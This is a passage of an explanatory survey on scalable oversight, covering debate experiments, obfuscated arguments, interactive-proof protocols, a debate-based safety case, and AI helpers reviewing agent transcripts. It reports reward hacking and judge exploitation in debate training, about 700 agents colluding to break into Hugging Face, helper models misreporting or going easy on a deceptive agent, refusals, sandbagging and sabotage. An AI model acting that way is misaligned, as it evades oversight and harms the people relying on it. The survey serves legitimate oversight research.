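| GPT-4 Turbo debaters, model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Debate made no difference when GPT-4 did the debating in 2023, partly because it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were right less often, 74% of the time, when GPT-4 argued for the right answer. GPT-4 also repeated quotations it had already used and often failed to respond to its opponent.

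Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In human consultancies, 52% of mistaken verdicts involved a judge who failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In human debates, 46% involved an honest debater who failed to use important evidence from the story. A more skilled consultant would make the first problem worse, while more skilled debaters would reduce the second, though the added skill would also help the dishonest debater.

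Judges in that study gave probabilities as well as answers. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of *p* scored log₂ *p*, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The average score was −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. Judges would have scored −1 by stopping immediately at 50%, so on this measure they did worse with consultancies than without them. The judges usually picked the right answer, but confident mistakes lowered scores sharply. A judge who was 95% sure of the wrong answer scored about −4.3.

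Khan and colleagues found that asking questions during the debate did not make human judges more accurate. In their tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters led the judges to the right answer more often, while more persuasive consultants led them to it less often. This is some of the best evidence for debate, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can still train a model to win.

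### Hidden texts and weak baselines

Both studies gave debate a favourable task. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess, so almost any genuine quotation helps. The judge can easily understand the evidence once a debater reveals it, and a debater who distorts the story faces an opponent who can quote the passage that contradicts it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could invent a different story. The engineer who has to approve the login code, by contrast, can open all sixty files but may not understand them.

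In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the advantage extends to tasks where the judge can see everything. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued over 128 questions from each of nine collections, and four models served as judges. Three collections came with an article that the judge could not see. Five hid nothing from the judge and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one combined text with images.

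Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, but debate did not always improve on their unaided answers. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but letting the judge read the article helped more. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge did better on its own, as did the judge that was as strong as the debaters and so had little to gain from their help.

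Debate looks so much better than consultancy partly because assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes it as the usual comparison in earlier debate experiments. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time after a debate. If experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes the consultant would be right 50% of the time, so debate would appear to raise accuracy by 25 points. But a real assistant normally argues for the answer it would choose itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so a judge who always believed it would be right 84% of the time, and debate would appear to lower accuracy by 9 points.

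Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested open consultancy, where the consultant defends its own answer, and a matching form of debate in which one debater does the same. On the questions with nothing hidden, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. But judges in a debate were much more likely to notice when the model had chosen a wrong answer, and somewhat more likely to reject a right one. These two effects may cancel out for someone who wants a single verdict, but a developer using the verdicts to train a model may find it worth rejecting some more right answers to avoid rewarding so many wrong ones.

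How capable the critic is relative to the judge may explain some of these mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy, the fairer baseline, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw both the problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed an answer and defended it, and in debates a second copy of the model decided for itself whether to agree.

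Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as they did without debate. In the other two pairings, debate made no significant difference. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and once a critic joined in, the judge checked claims much less often and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both problems before relying on a critic.

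Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, leaving only the answer and the critic's first response, and the verdicts were just as good. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one. These results don't fit the theory well, because it relies on many rounds. If Bob could speak only once, he couldn't expose Alice's false total. The debates in these experiments seem to have helped mainly by supplying a second opinion, much as the critics in the previous section did. They provide little evidence that longer debates can settle questions that a single critique cannot.

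### Human judges with beliefs of their own

The early experiments used fictional stories, so judges had no prior opinions about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, had to decide whether the claims were true. GPT-4o argued one or both sides, citing sources.

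Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancies with an assigned answer. Judges with mainstream views benefited most from having an opponent. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges ended up 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference the main text reports as not statistically significant.

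*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with newer models. Its 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single consultant that had an assigned answer, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

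The gain is smaller than it looks because there were only two options, so participants who started at 41.3% would have reached about 50% by ignoring their beliefs and guessing. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement improved judgements of a different statement on the same topic. The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant, although they describe the benefit as carrying over. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, had a clearer effect, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

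When models judged the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. These judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate had less room to help. Even so, developers who use a model as a cheap substitute for human judges cannot assume that it will respond to a debate as people do.

Human judges have done better with debate than with assigned consultancy in four studies with different debaters and subjects. None of the studies compared debate with open consultancy, so they don't meet the standard that Recchia and colleagues set. People who simply accepted the answer of a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 might well have scored more than 57.6%.

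### Using debate to train models

Most of these experiments prompted already trained models to debate, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models. An early attempt at such training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used questions about stories the judge couldn't see. It found a small but significant link between a model's skill at winning debates and how much its debates helped the judge answer correctly.

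Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, moved to a task with no hidden information. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight earned 0.75. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued about it before the vote. The critic received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example.

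Without the critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the model's accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. Keeping accuracy steady is probably more useful than the 2.1-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

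The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from giving longer explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which a similar set-up made the solver more accurate but taught the critic to win with spurious complaints.

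When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, but letting the solver answer the critique offset this. A second exchange can therefore help in training, though it added little in the earlier tests of finished models. These results come from mathematics problems with exact answers and a judge that never changed, and no human judges took part.

### Persuasion without truth

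Training a model to win debates also trains it to persuade, and current models are already very good at that. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and debaters from world championships, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

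An overseer who talks to a single model this persuasive has good reason to worry. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can offset the model's skill, but the judge will do better than chance only if arguing for the truth is itself an advantage. In the Elo rating system from chess, which Khan and colleagues used, a debater rated *d* points above its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Two copies of the same model have equal skill, so if skill were all that mattered, each would win half the time. If arguing for the truth were worth 100 points, the judge would be right 64% of the time, and if it were worth 200 points, 76% of the time.

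In the hidden-story debates, arguing for the correct answer gave debaters an advantage, which grew as they became more persuasive. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, arguing for the correct answer also helped on questions with nothing hidden, but the advantage did not clearly grow with skill. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters made little difference.

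The truth may have an advantage partly because current models are poor at defending claims they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs. Developers have trained current models to be honest, so models that have practised lying may not have this difficulty. A model can also believe something false. A zero-sum reward discourages two debaters from cooperating to deceive the judge but does not rule it out.

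Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of the AI's advantage to how much information it could supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Word limits in debates therefore save the judge's time and also stop either side from winning just by saying more. However, a short false objection can take a long explanation to answer, so an equal limit may favour the debater who is wrong.

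## Can a person check an argument that is too long to read?

A word limit suits a question that a short exchange can settle, but some correct answers need long arguments. In the previous section's example, Bob could expose Alice's false total because he had done every addition and knew which subtotal was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which the honest side often didn't know where the error was. Barnes and Christiano had been testing the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, and had changed its rules several times to stop dishonest tactics such as evasion and ambiguity. They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that nobody can locate efficiently.

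The debates were about physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer by repeating a simple procedure:

1. Choose a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the claim would support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
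3. Assert that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it.
4. If the opponent challenges either assertion, defend it in the same way.

If the answer is wrong, at least one of the two assertions must be false. But neither the dishonest debater nor the opponent knows where the error is, so the opponent has little better than an even chance of attacking a false assertion.

One of their examples, slightly adapted, concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Quick tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal a factor. Suppose the dishonest debater says that it is prime. Any number that is not prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the possible factors up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without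 knowing roughly where a factor lies. If they could identify the false claim at every further split, they could factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge can learn that factoring is much harder than proving that a test for primes works. They worried more about the physics arguments, because they could build obfuscated ones for all the physics questions they were studying and saw no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments.

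### Why "some step is wrong" does not help

An honest debater who faces such an argument can only say, correctly, that it has a mistake somewhere. The dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument, so the judge can't tell who is right. The honest arguments in these debates were long too. Some had about thirty claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

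The judge could check some steps at random, but this rarely helps. If one step in 1,000 is bad, checking ten at random finds it 1% of the time, and the judge would have to check 500 for an even chance of finding it. If the judge starts out thinking the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, ten checks that find no mistake lower that chance only to 49.7%. The judge will therefore be wrong about many conclusions, whether they accept all such arguments or reject them all.

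An honest expert may not be able to give a shorter argument, because experts often know things through experience, using concepts that a layperson lacks. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could support with an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The same may be true of a model that has learned from an enormous number of examples.

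They concluded that a judge can trust this kind of argument in two situations: when it is small enough that a search would find a single flaw, or when its conclusion holds unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either sort of argument.

### Debaters who can do every step

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, but their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead uses debaters that run in polynomial time, meaning their number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The judge does far less work than the debaters.

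They describe the task as a computation that sometimes pauses for a person's judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is acceptable. Each question to the person is called an oracle query, because computer scientists use the word "oracle" for a source of answers whose inner workings the computation has no access to.

The paper's example is a legal contract with 10,000 clauses that is sound only if a person would accept every one. Alice says the contract is sound. Bob predicts what the person would say about each clause and objects to clause 6,212. The person then reads that clause and decides who is right, making one judgement instead of 10,000.

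Obfuscation is not a problem here because Bob can do the whole computation himself, so he always knows where Alice's account departs from it. The method does not cover answers that a model reached through experience and cannot break into steps. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object to three further assumptions: that the two models have a proper incentive to debate, that they are equally able, and that one of them tells the truth.

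### Putting odds on every step

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, designed to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the method. Alice, the prover, breaks her conclusion into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Bob only has to give sensible probabilities, whereas in earlier versions of debate he would lose if he could not point to the flaw in Alice's argument. People still judge the small claims at the end of the debate.

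Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, all of which must hold. Bob doesn't know which one fails, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the probability that every step holds is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The argument therefore does not establish its conclusion, and Alice cannot show that any single estimate is far off.

But Bob could give the same estimates for a sound argument of the same length. If he raised each estimate from 99.9% to 99.99%, the overall probability would rise to 90%. The verdict would then depend on a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in each estimate, which neither debater could defend.

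The guarantee therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the conclusion. An argument that draws on many independent pieces of evidence can be stable, because several of them could be wrong without affecting the result. When a question fails this condition, the protocol returns no answer. Buhl and colleagues point out that this is safe, but the protocol would be of little use if most important questions were unstable.

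In online comments, Irving lists other conditions, including compactness and Alice knowing how to answer the claims correctly. Bob must also have the same heuristics (learned rules of thumb) as Alice, so in practice the two should be the same model or similar ones. If Alice were much stronger, Irving would expect her to find arguments that Bob could not defend against.

One of the researchers who had run the human debates praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The researcher argued that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look just like them, and the researcher thought the new protocol did not solve the original examples. A defender of the protocol replied that most people who knew about the problem had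 not realised that it can only stop a judge from accepting true answers, and that the result should change their minds significantly.

More theory may not settle how often the problem arises in practice. It could be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build for most questions or because honest debaters can usually find a stable argument. Irving thinks the oversight experiments since 2018 have been too weak to detect the problem, and he wants both more debates with people and sets of questions chosen to provoke obfuscation.

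### Checking a single model

An overseer who doubts one model may have no better reason to trust a second. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the second debater and used interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover that may be lying answers questions from a weaker verifier to try to convince it that a claim is true. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, and under a good protocol it is very likely to reject a false claim whatever the prover says.

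One prover is enough to settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate covers. But the proof requires a full mathematical description of the computation, and nobody can describe a person's judgement that way. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan also proved that no efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all of a million unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check every one.

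Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the method to robust computations. For example, a computation is robust to a 1% error rate if changing up to 1% of the human answers cannot change its result. Their most efficient protocol for such computations has four steps.

1. The model lists every question that the computation would put to a person, together with the answer it claims the person would give.
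2. It sends the verifier a short code calculated from the list. If the model later changed an entry, the code would no longer match.
3. It proves, using existing methods for ordinary computations, that the answers on the list lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks entries at random, the model reveals them, and a person answers those questions.

If the claimed result is false, more than 1% of the answers on the list must be wrong, because a list with fewer errors would have led to the true result. Each random check therefore has less than a 99% chance of landing on a correct answer. The chance that 300 checks all land on correct answers is less than 0.99^300, which is under 5%. With 1,375 checks, it falls below one in a million. These chances are the same whether the list has a hundred thousand entries or a billion.

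The code in step 2 relies on cryptography, so it stops only cheats with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that stops cheats with any amount of computing power but takes the verifier longer.

Another of their protocols works without robustness when the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, and it needs only one query. Two different polynomials of degree ten, for example, have the same value at no more than ten points, so comparing them at one point chosen at random from a million will almost certainly expose a difference. Programmers can convert a fixed database into such a polynomial. To do the same with a person's judgements, they would first have to collect all of them, which is the work the overseer wanted to avoid.

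### Rewinding the model

A developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, which nobody can do with a human witness. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to replace the cryptographic code.

A model that isn't held to its list could wait to see which entries the verifier asks about and make up the others to fit. The verifier can prevent this by restoring the same saved state of the model before each question. The model then can't take the other questions into account, so its answers are as fixed as if it had written them all down in advance. Barnes and Christiano had proposed a similar rule to prevent ambiguity in debates. Under their rule, a debater's opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier, which doesn't know what has happened in the debate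 since.

Guan and colleagues prove that, for robust computations, a cheating model can make the verifier accept a false result at most a third of the time, however much computing power the model has. Repeating the protocol 26 times would bring that chance below one in a trillion. The number of human judgements depends on how robust the computation is and hardly at all on its length. The verifier has to process a description of the computation once beforehand.

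The guarantee holds only if the verifier rewinds every place the model can store information. A model in a sealed test environment might meet this condition, but an agent that can write to outside files or send messages to other agents would not. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring the model, although for a large model each restoration means copying its state.

The protocol was tested on MNIST, the handwritten digits used in the original debate experiment. The oracle was a classifier like that experiment's judge, which predicts a digit from six inked pixels. For each image, the computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views, checked whether it identified a particular digit in each, and took the majority answer. The number of views ranged from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million).

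The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the figure stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. This is because, typically, about 31% of the classifier's answers would have had to change before the majority did. If the result were false, a random check would therefore fail to find a wrong answer at most 69% of the time, and the chance of 77 checks all failing would be less than one in a trillion (0.69^77). If changing 1% of the answers had been enough to change the result, the same level of certainty would have taken about 2,800 checks.

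Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They chose 50 images for which the result was robust, and no person answered any of the queries. They also acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority on its own by sampling about as many views. The protocol is useful only for computations that do something more complicated with the answers, such as using earlier answers to choose later questions, and the experiment included none of these. The experiment shows that the method runs in a tolerable time, with the model taking about sixty times as long as the plain computation at the largest sizes.

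### Which questions are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that would change if a few answers were different does not mean much. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This protects against scattered mistakes, but it cannot make every question robust. If one clause in the 10,000-clause contract is unacceptable and ten people judge every clause, ten of the 100,000 answers concern the bad clause. That is 0.01%, the same share as when one person judged each clause. The engineer's login code has the same problem, because a single line may let a stranger in. Guan and colleagues motivate their work with the task of reading hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. One email could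 settle that question, and then the computation would not be robust either.

Questions about proportions are better candidates. If 70% of the complaints in a large archive are about late deliveries, misreading a small number of them could not change the conclusion that most complaints are about late deliveries.

An overseer can also replace a fragile question with a weaker but robust one. If they read 300 clauses chosen at random and find them all acceptable, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the clauses are bad. A contract of 10,000 clauses could still contain up to 99 bad ones. This may be good enough for training a model, where scattered errors do limited harm, but a company about to sign the contract needs someone to find any bad clause. For that, the overseer must again rely on a critic or debater that can find the clause and has an incentive to report it.

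### When the person makes the mistake

In the work on debate and single provers described above, the person's judgements define what is correct, and a program does the rest of the checking without error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead considers a person who does the checking and sometimes makes mistakes.

In their set-up, the person repeatedly chooses something to check and the model supplies the details. Each check the claim passes adds to the evidence for it. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a level fixed in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or if they run out of rounds. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers. For example, if an organiser checks one of a conference schedule's 500 requirements at random, a schedule that breaks any of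 them has at least a 1 in 500 chance of failing. Asking the model to explain itself may help the organiser decide what to check next, but the explanation doesn't count as evidence.

Some checks take much less work than redoing the calculation. Multiplying two 100-by-100 tables of numbers by the usual method takes a million multiplications. Freivalds' check tests a proposed answer with at most 30,000. It multiplies the second table by a random list of zeros and ones, then multiplies the first table by the result. It also multiplies the proposed answer by the same random list and compares the two final lists. A wrong answer passes at most half the time.

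Suppose a person does each of these checks correctly 97% of the time. In the worst case, every mistake lets a false answer pass, so a false answer passes one check at most 53% of the time. But a mistake can also make a correct answer fail. The table shows how this limits the number of checks worth doing.

| Number of checks | False answer accepted, at most | Correct answer accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
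| 1 | 53% | 97% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 74% |

Zhang and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind, which hold even if the rounds are not independent. They also show that a series of small checks can meet targets for both types of error when one large check with the same total effort cannot. Their example is a matrix product like this one, but they assumed how much effort each check would take.

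The paper's tests involved only models. One model questioned another on difficult exam questions, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate for some tasks and pairs of models but not others. The evidence the paper cites from people is discouraging. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A protocol that requires a person to judge single steps correctly 97% of the time may therefore be too demanding, at least on subjects the person doesn't know well.

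### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a program can check every step of a long argument. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a program can confirm each step follows from the ones before it. A proof with one bad step in a million fails, so an obfuscated argument cannot succeed in Lean, whether a person or an untrusted model wrote it.

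Even when a program checks a proof, a person still has to read the statement being proved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a version of one of their theorems about debate in Lean, a proof-checking program. Lean can check that the theorem follows from their definitions, but not that the definitions describe real debates. In particular, it can't check that people behave like an oracle when they judge a contract clause.

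Definitions can also mislead in small ways. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero), because there are no negative natural numbers. A reader who takes the minus sign in its everyday sense may think a theorem is stronger than it is. A theorem may also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions. Anyone relying on a theorem should read its statement and the definitions it uses, and have Lean list any assumptions the author left unproved.

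This is often far less reading than the proof itself, which matters more as models write more mathematics. Guan and colleagues mention recent claimed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis by AI systems, which are still under review. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. It implies that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*. Guan and colleagues cite an OpenAI manuscript dated 17 October 2026 and revised eight days later, and another credited to Anthropic's Claude. If a manuscript like these came with a complete Lean proof, reviewers could concentrate on whether the proof defines 3-SAT and running time correctly. Without one, they would have to look for a mistake anywhere in the argument.

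Most of what an overseer wants to know has no formal statement to check. Nobody can write in Lean that a contract protects the buyer or that a research plan is sensible. An engineer could write a precise definition of a secure login and ask for a proof that the code meets it, but an attacker may get in by a route the definition doesn't cover.

### What a safety case would still need

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They answered with a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is a company where an AI agent does AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

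The developer trains the agent through debate until it is honest in nearly all cases, and keeps training it while it is in use. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the result of an imaginary process in which debaters write out every possible argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same verdicts by following only one branch.

The case also depends on the agent needing many bad actions to do serious harm. If it takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% are bad, it can take about ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume that each of these could be as harmful as possible, so the case works only if effective sabotage takes many more than ten. It doesn't apply where a single action could cause a catastrophe.

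They conclude that the argument is "not that strong with current techniques", and list what is missing:

- The debate protocol has to defeat obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate might do so, but it needs stability, and nobody knows how many important questions are stable.
- Training has to find the debaters' best strategies in a realistic amount of time. The existing proofs do not show that ordinary training methods will.
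- The agent must not hold back during training. It could avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, and developers have no reliable way to rule this out.
- A debater must not be able to win by using a word in one sense in one part of the argument and in another sense elsewhere. Prover-estimator debate does not prevent this, because each person judges only a small part.
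- The people who judge the final claims must not share systematic errors, which would not average out over training.
- The developer has to know how far honest answers lead to safe actions, and what to do when a few mistakes could be disastrous.

Buhl and colleagues think progress on all of these is possible, and they expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts. In online comments, Irving, one of the group, separates the safety of debate into two questions: whether the imaginary process would give safe answers, even with small variations, and whether training through debate produces something close to that process. If people are systematically biased, the imaginary process itself can give unsafe answers, regardless of training. Irving thinks some protocols might withstand certain kinds of bias, but he regards this as a big unsolved issue. He is particularly concerned about organisations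 that plan to use these methods to oversee automated safety research, since "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

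## Can helper models review records that no person could read, and who checks the helpers?

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues concerns a single AI agent's work. Many agents working at once leave far more to read. In the summer of 2026, three people had six days to understand the records from such a group.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

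OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. Over three visits to OpenAI's offices, they worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word). If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to finish them.

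The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to helper models. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched the transcripts for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. Many of these copies managed large teams of other copies. OpenAI supplied the model credits for free, and the work used about $400,000 of them. The helpers wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, and each researcher would have had to read more than 55 pages a day to get through it.

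### What the helpers got wrong

One helper left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for one form of misconduct found 96 cases but missed several others that the researchers came across. Helpers estimated that at least 20% of agents had shown an interest in that misconduct under a narrow definition, and about 50% under a looser one that included related conduct.

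GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, a helper's summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another helper to check, it said the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action. The news site Semafor compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his accomplices approved the robbery. METR found no outright lie in either helper's account, so checking each statement for accuracy might not have caught these failures.

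The researchers found it difficult to check the helpers' work by hand. A passage from a transcript often made little sense without much of the surrounding context. The helpers' reports were long and hard to follow, and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The researchers had to take much of the helpers' output on trust.

They had more success with narrow questions whose answers they could look up. They checked how complete their transcripts were by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the action that sent each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also had to estimate when each action took place, and they tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time, but there is no similar record of an agent's motives.

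GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it, and nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model. METR did not notice the helpers lying, but it could not rule this out and was not confident it would have caught them. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote that the helpers were about as capable as the agents they were investigating. He half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI.

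METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the helpers' errors. But without the helpers, almost all of the records would have gone unread, and METR says a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible".

### Scoring an AI investigator

*How good are slop-vestigators* describes a test of this kind of work that another group of researchers built a few weeks later. They used a separate incident in which OpenAI agents left messages for one another on an obscure German wiki. People had already investigated it and published the logs and a report. The test gives a model the logs and up to two hours to write its own report. Most of the score depends on how many of 38 findings from the human report it recovers, and the rest on the quality of its summary.

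Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of the twelve models, at 51.5%, although in most of its longer runs it refused part of the work and an older model took over. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra only 38.4%. A finding that a report only half covers earns nothing, so a score of 50% does not mean that the model completely missed half of the findings.

Helpers also affected the test itself. The researchers asked an agent to count the words in the human report to help set a fair length limit. It counted only part of the report, so they set the limit at 3,000 words, although the human investigators had written about 5,000 words of prose. With a 5,000-word limit, the retested models scored about three points higher on average, and GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher. The grader was also a model, and its marks were close to a person's in 26 of 30 cases. But the comparison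 was not independent, because that person had seen the model's marks and changed only the ones they disagreed with.

OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company. To test whether they were protecting OpenAI, the researchers altered the logs to point to Anthropic instead. OpenAI's models were still reluctant to name a company, and the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that they favoured OpenAI. One commenter objected that a model might recognise its own writing style even with the names changed. Another pointed out that much of METR's difficulty was in realising that data was missing and asking for more, whereas this test supplies a fixed set of logs.

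### Finding misconduct in a single transcript

A helper's verdict on one transcript is easier to grade than a whole investigation. METR's *MALT* (2025) collects 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks, for use in testing such verdicts. Its two main categories of misconduct are reward hacking (getting a good score by exploiting the task or ignoring its rules) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, including all those with a misconduct label.

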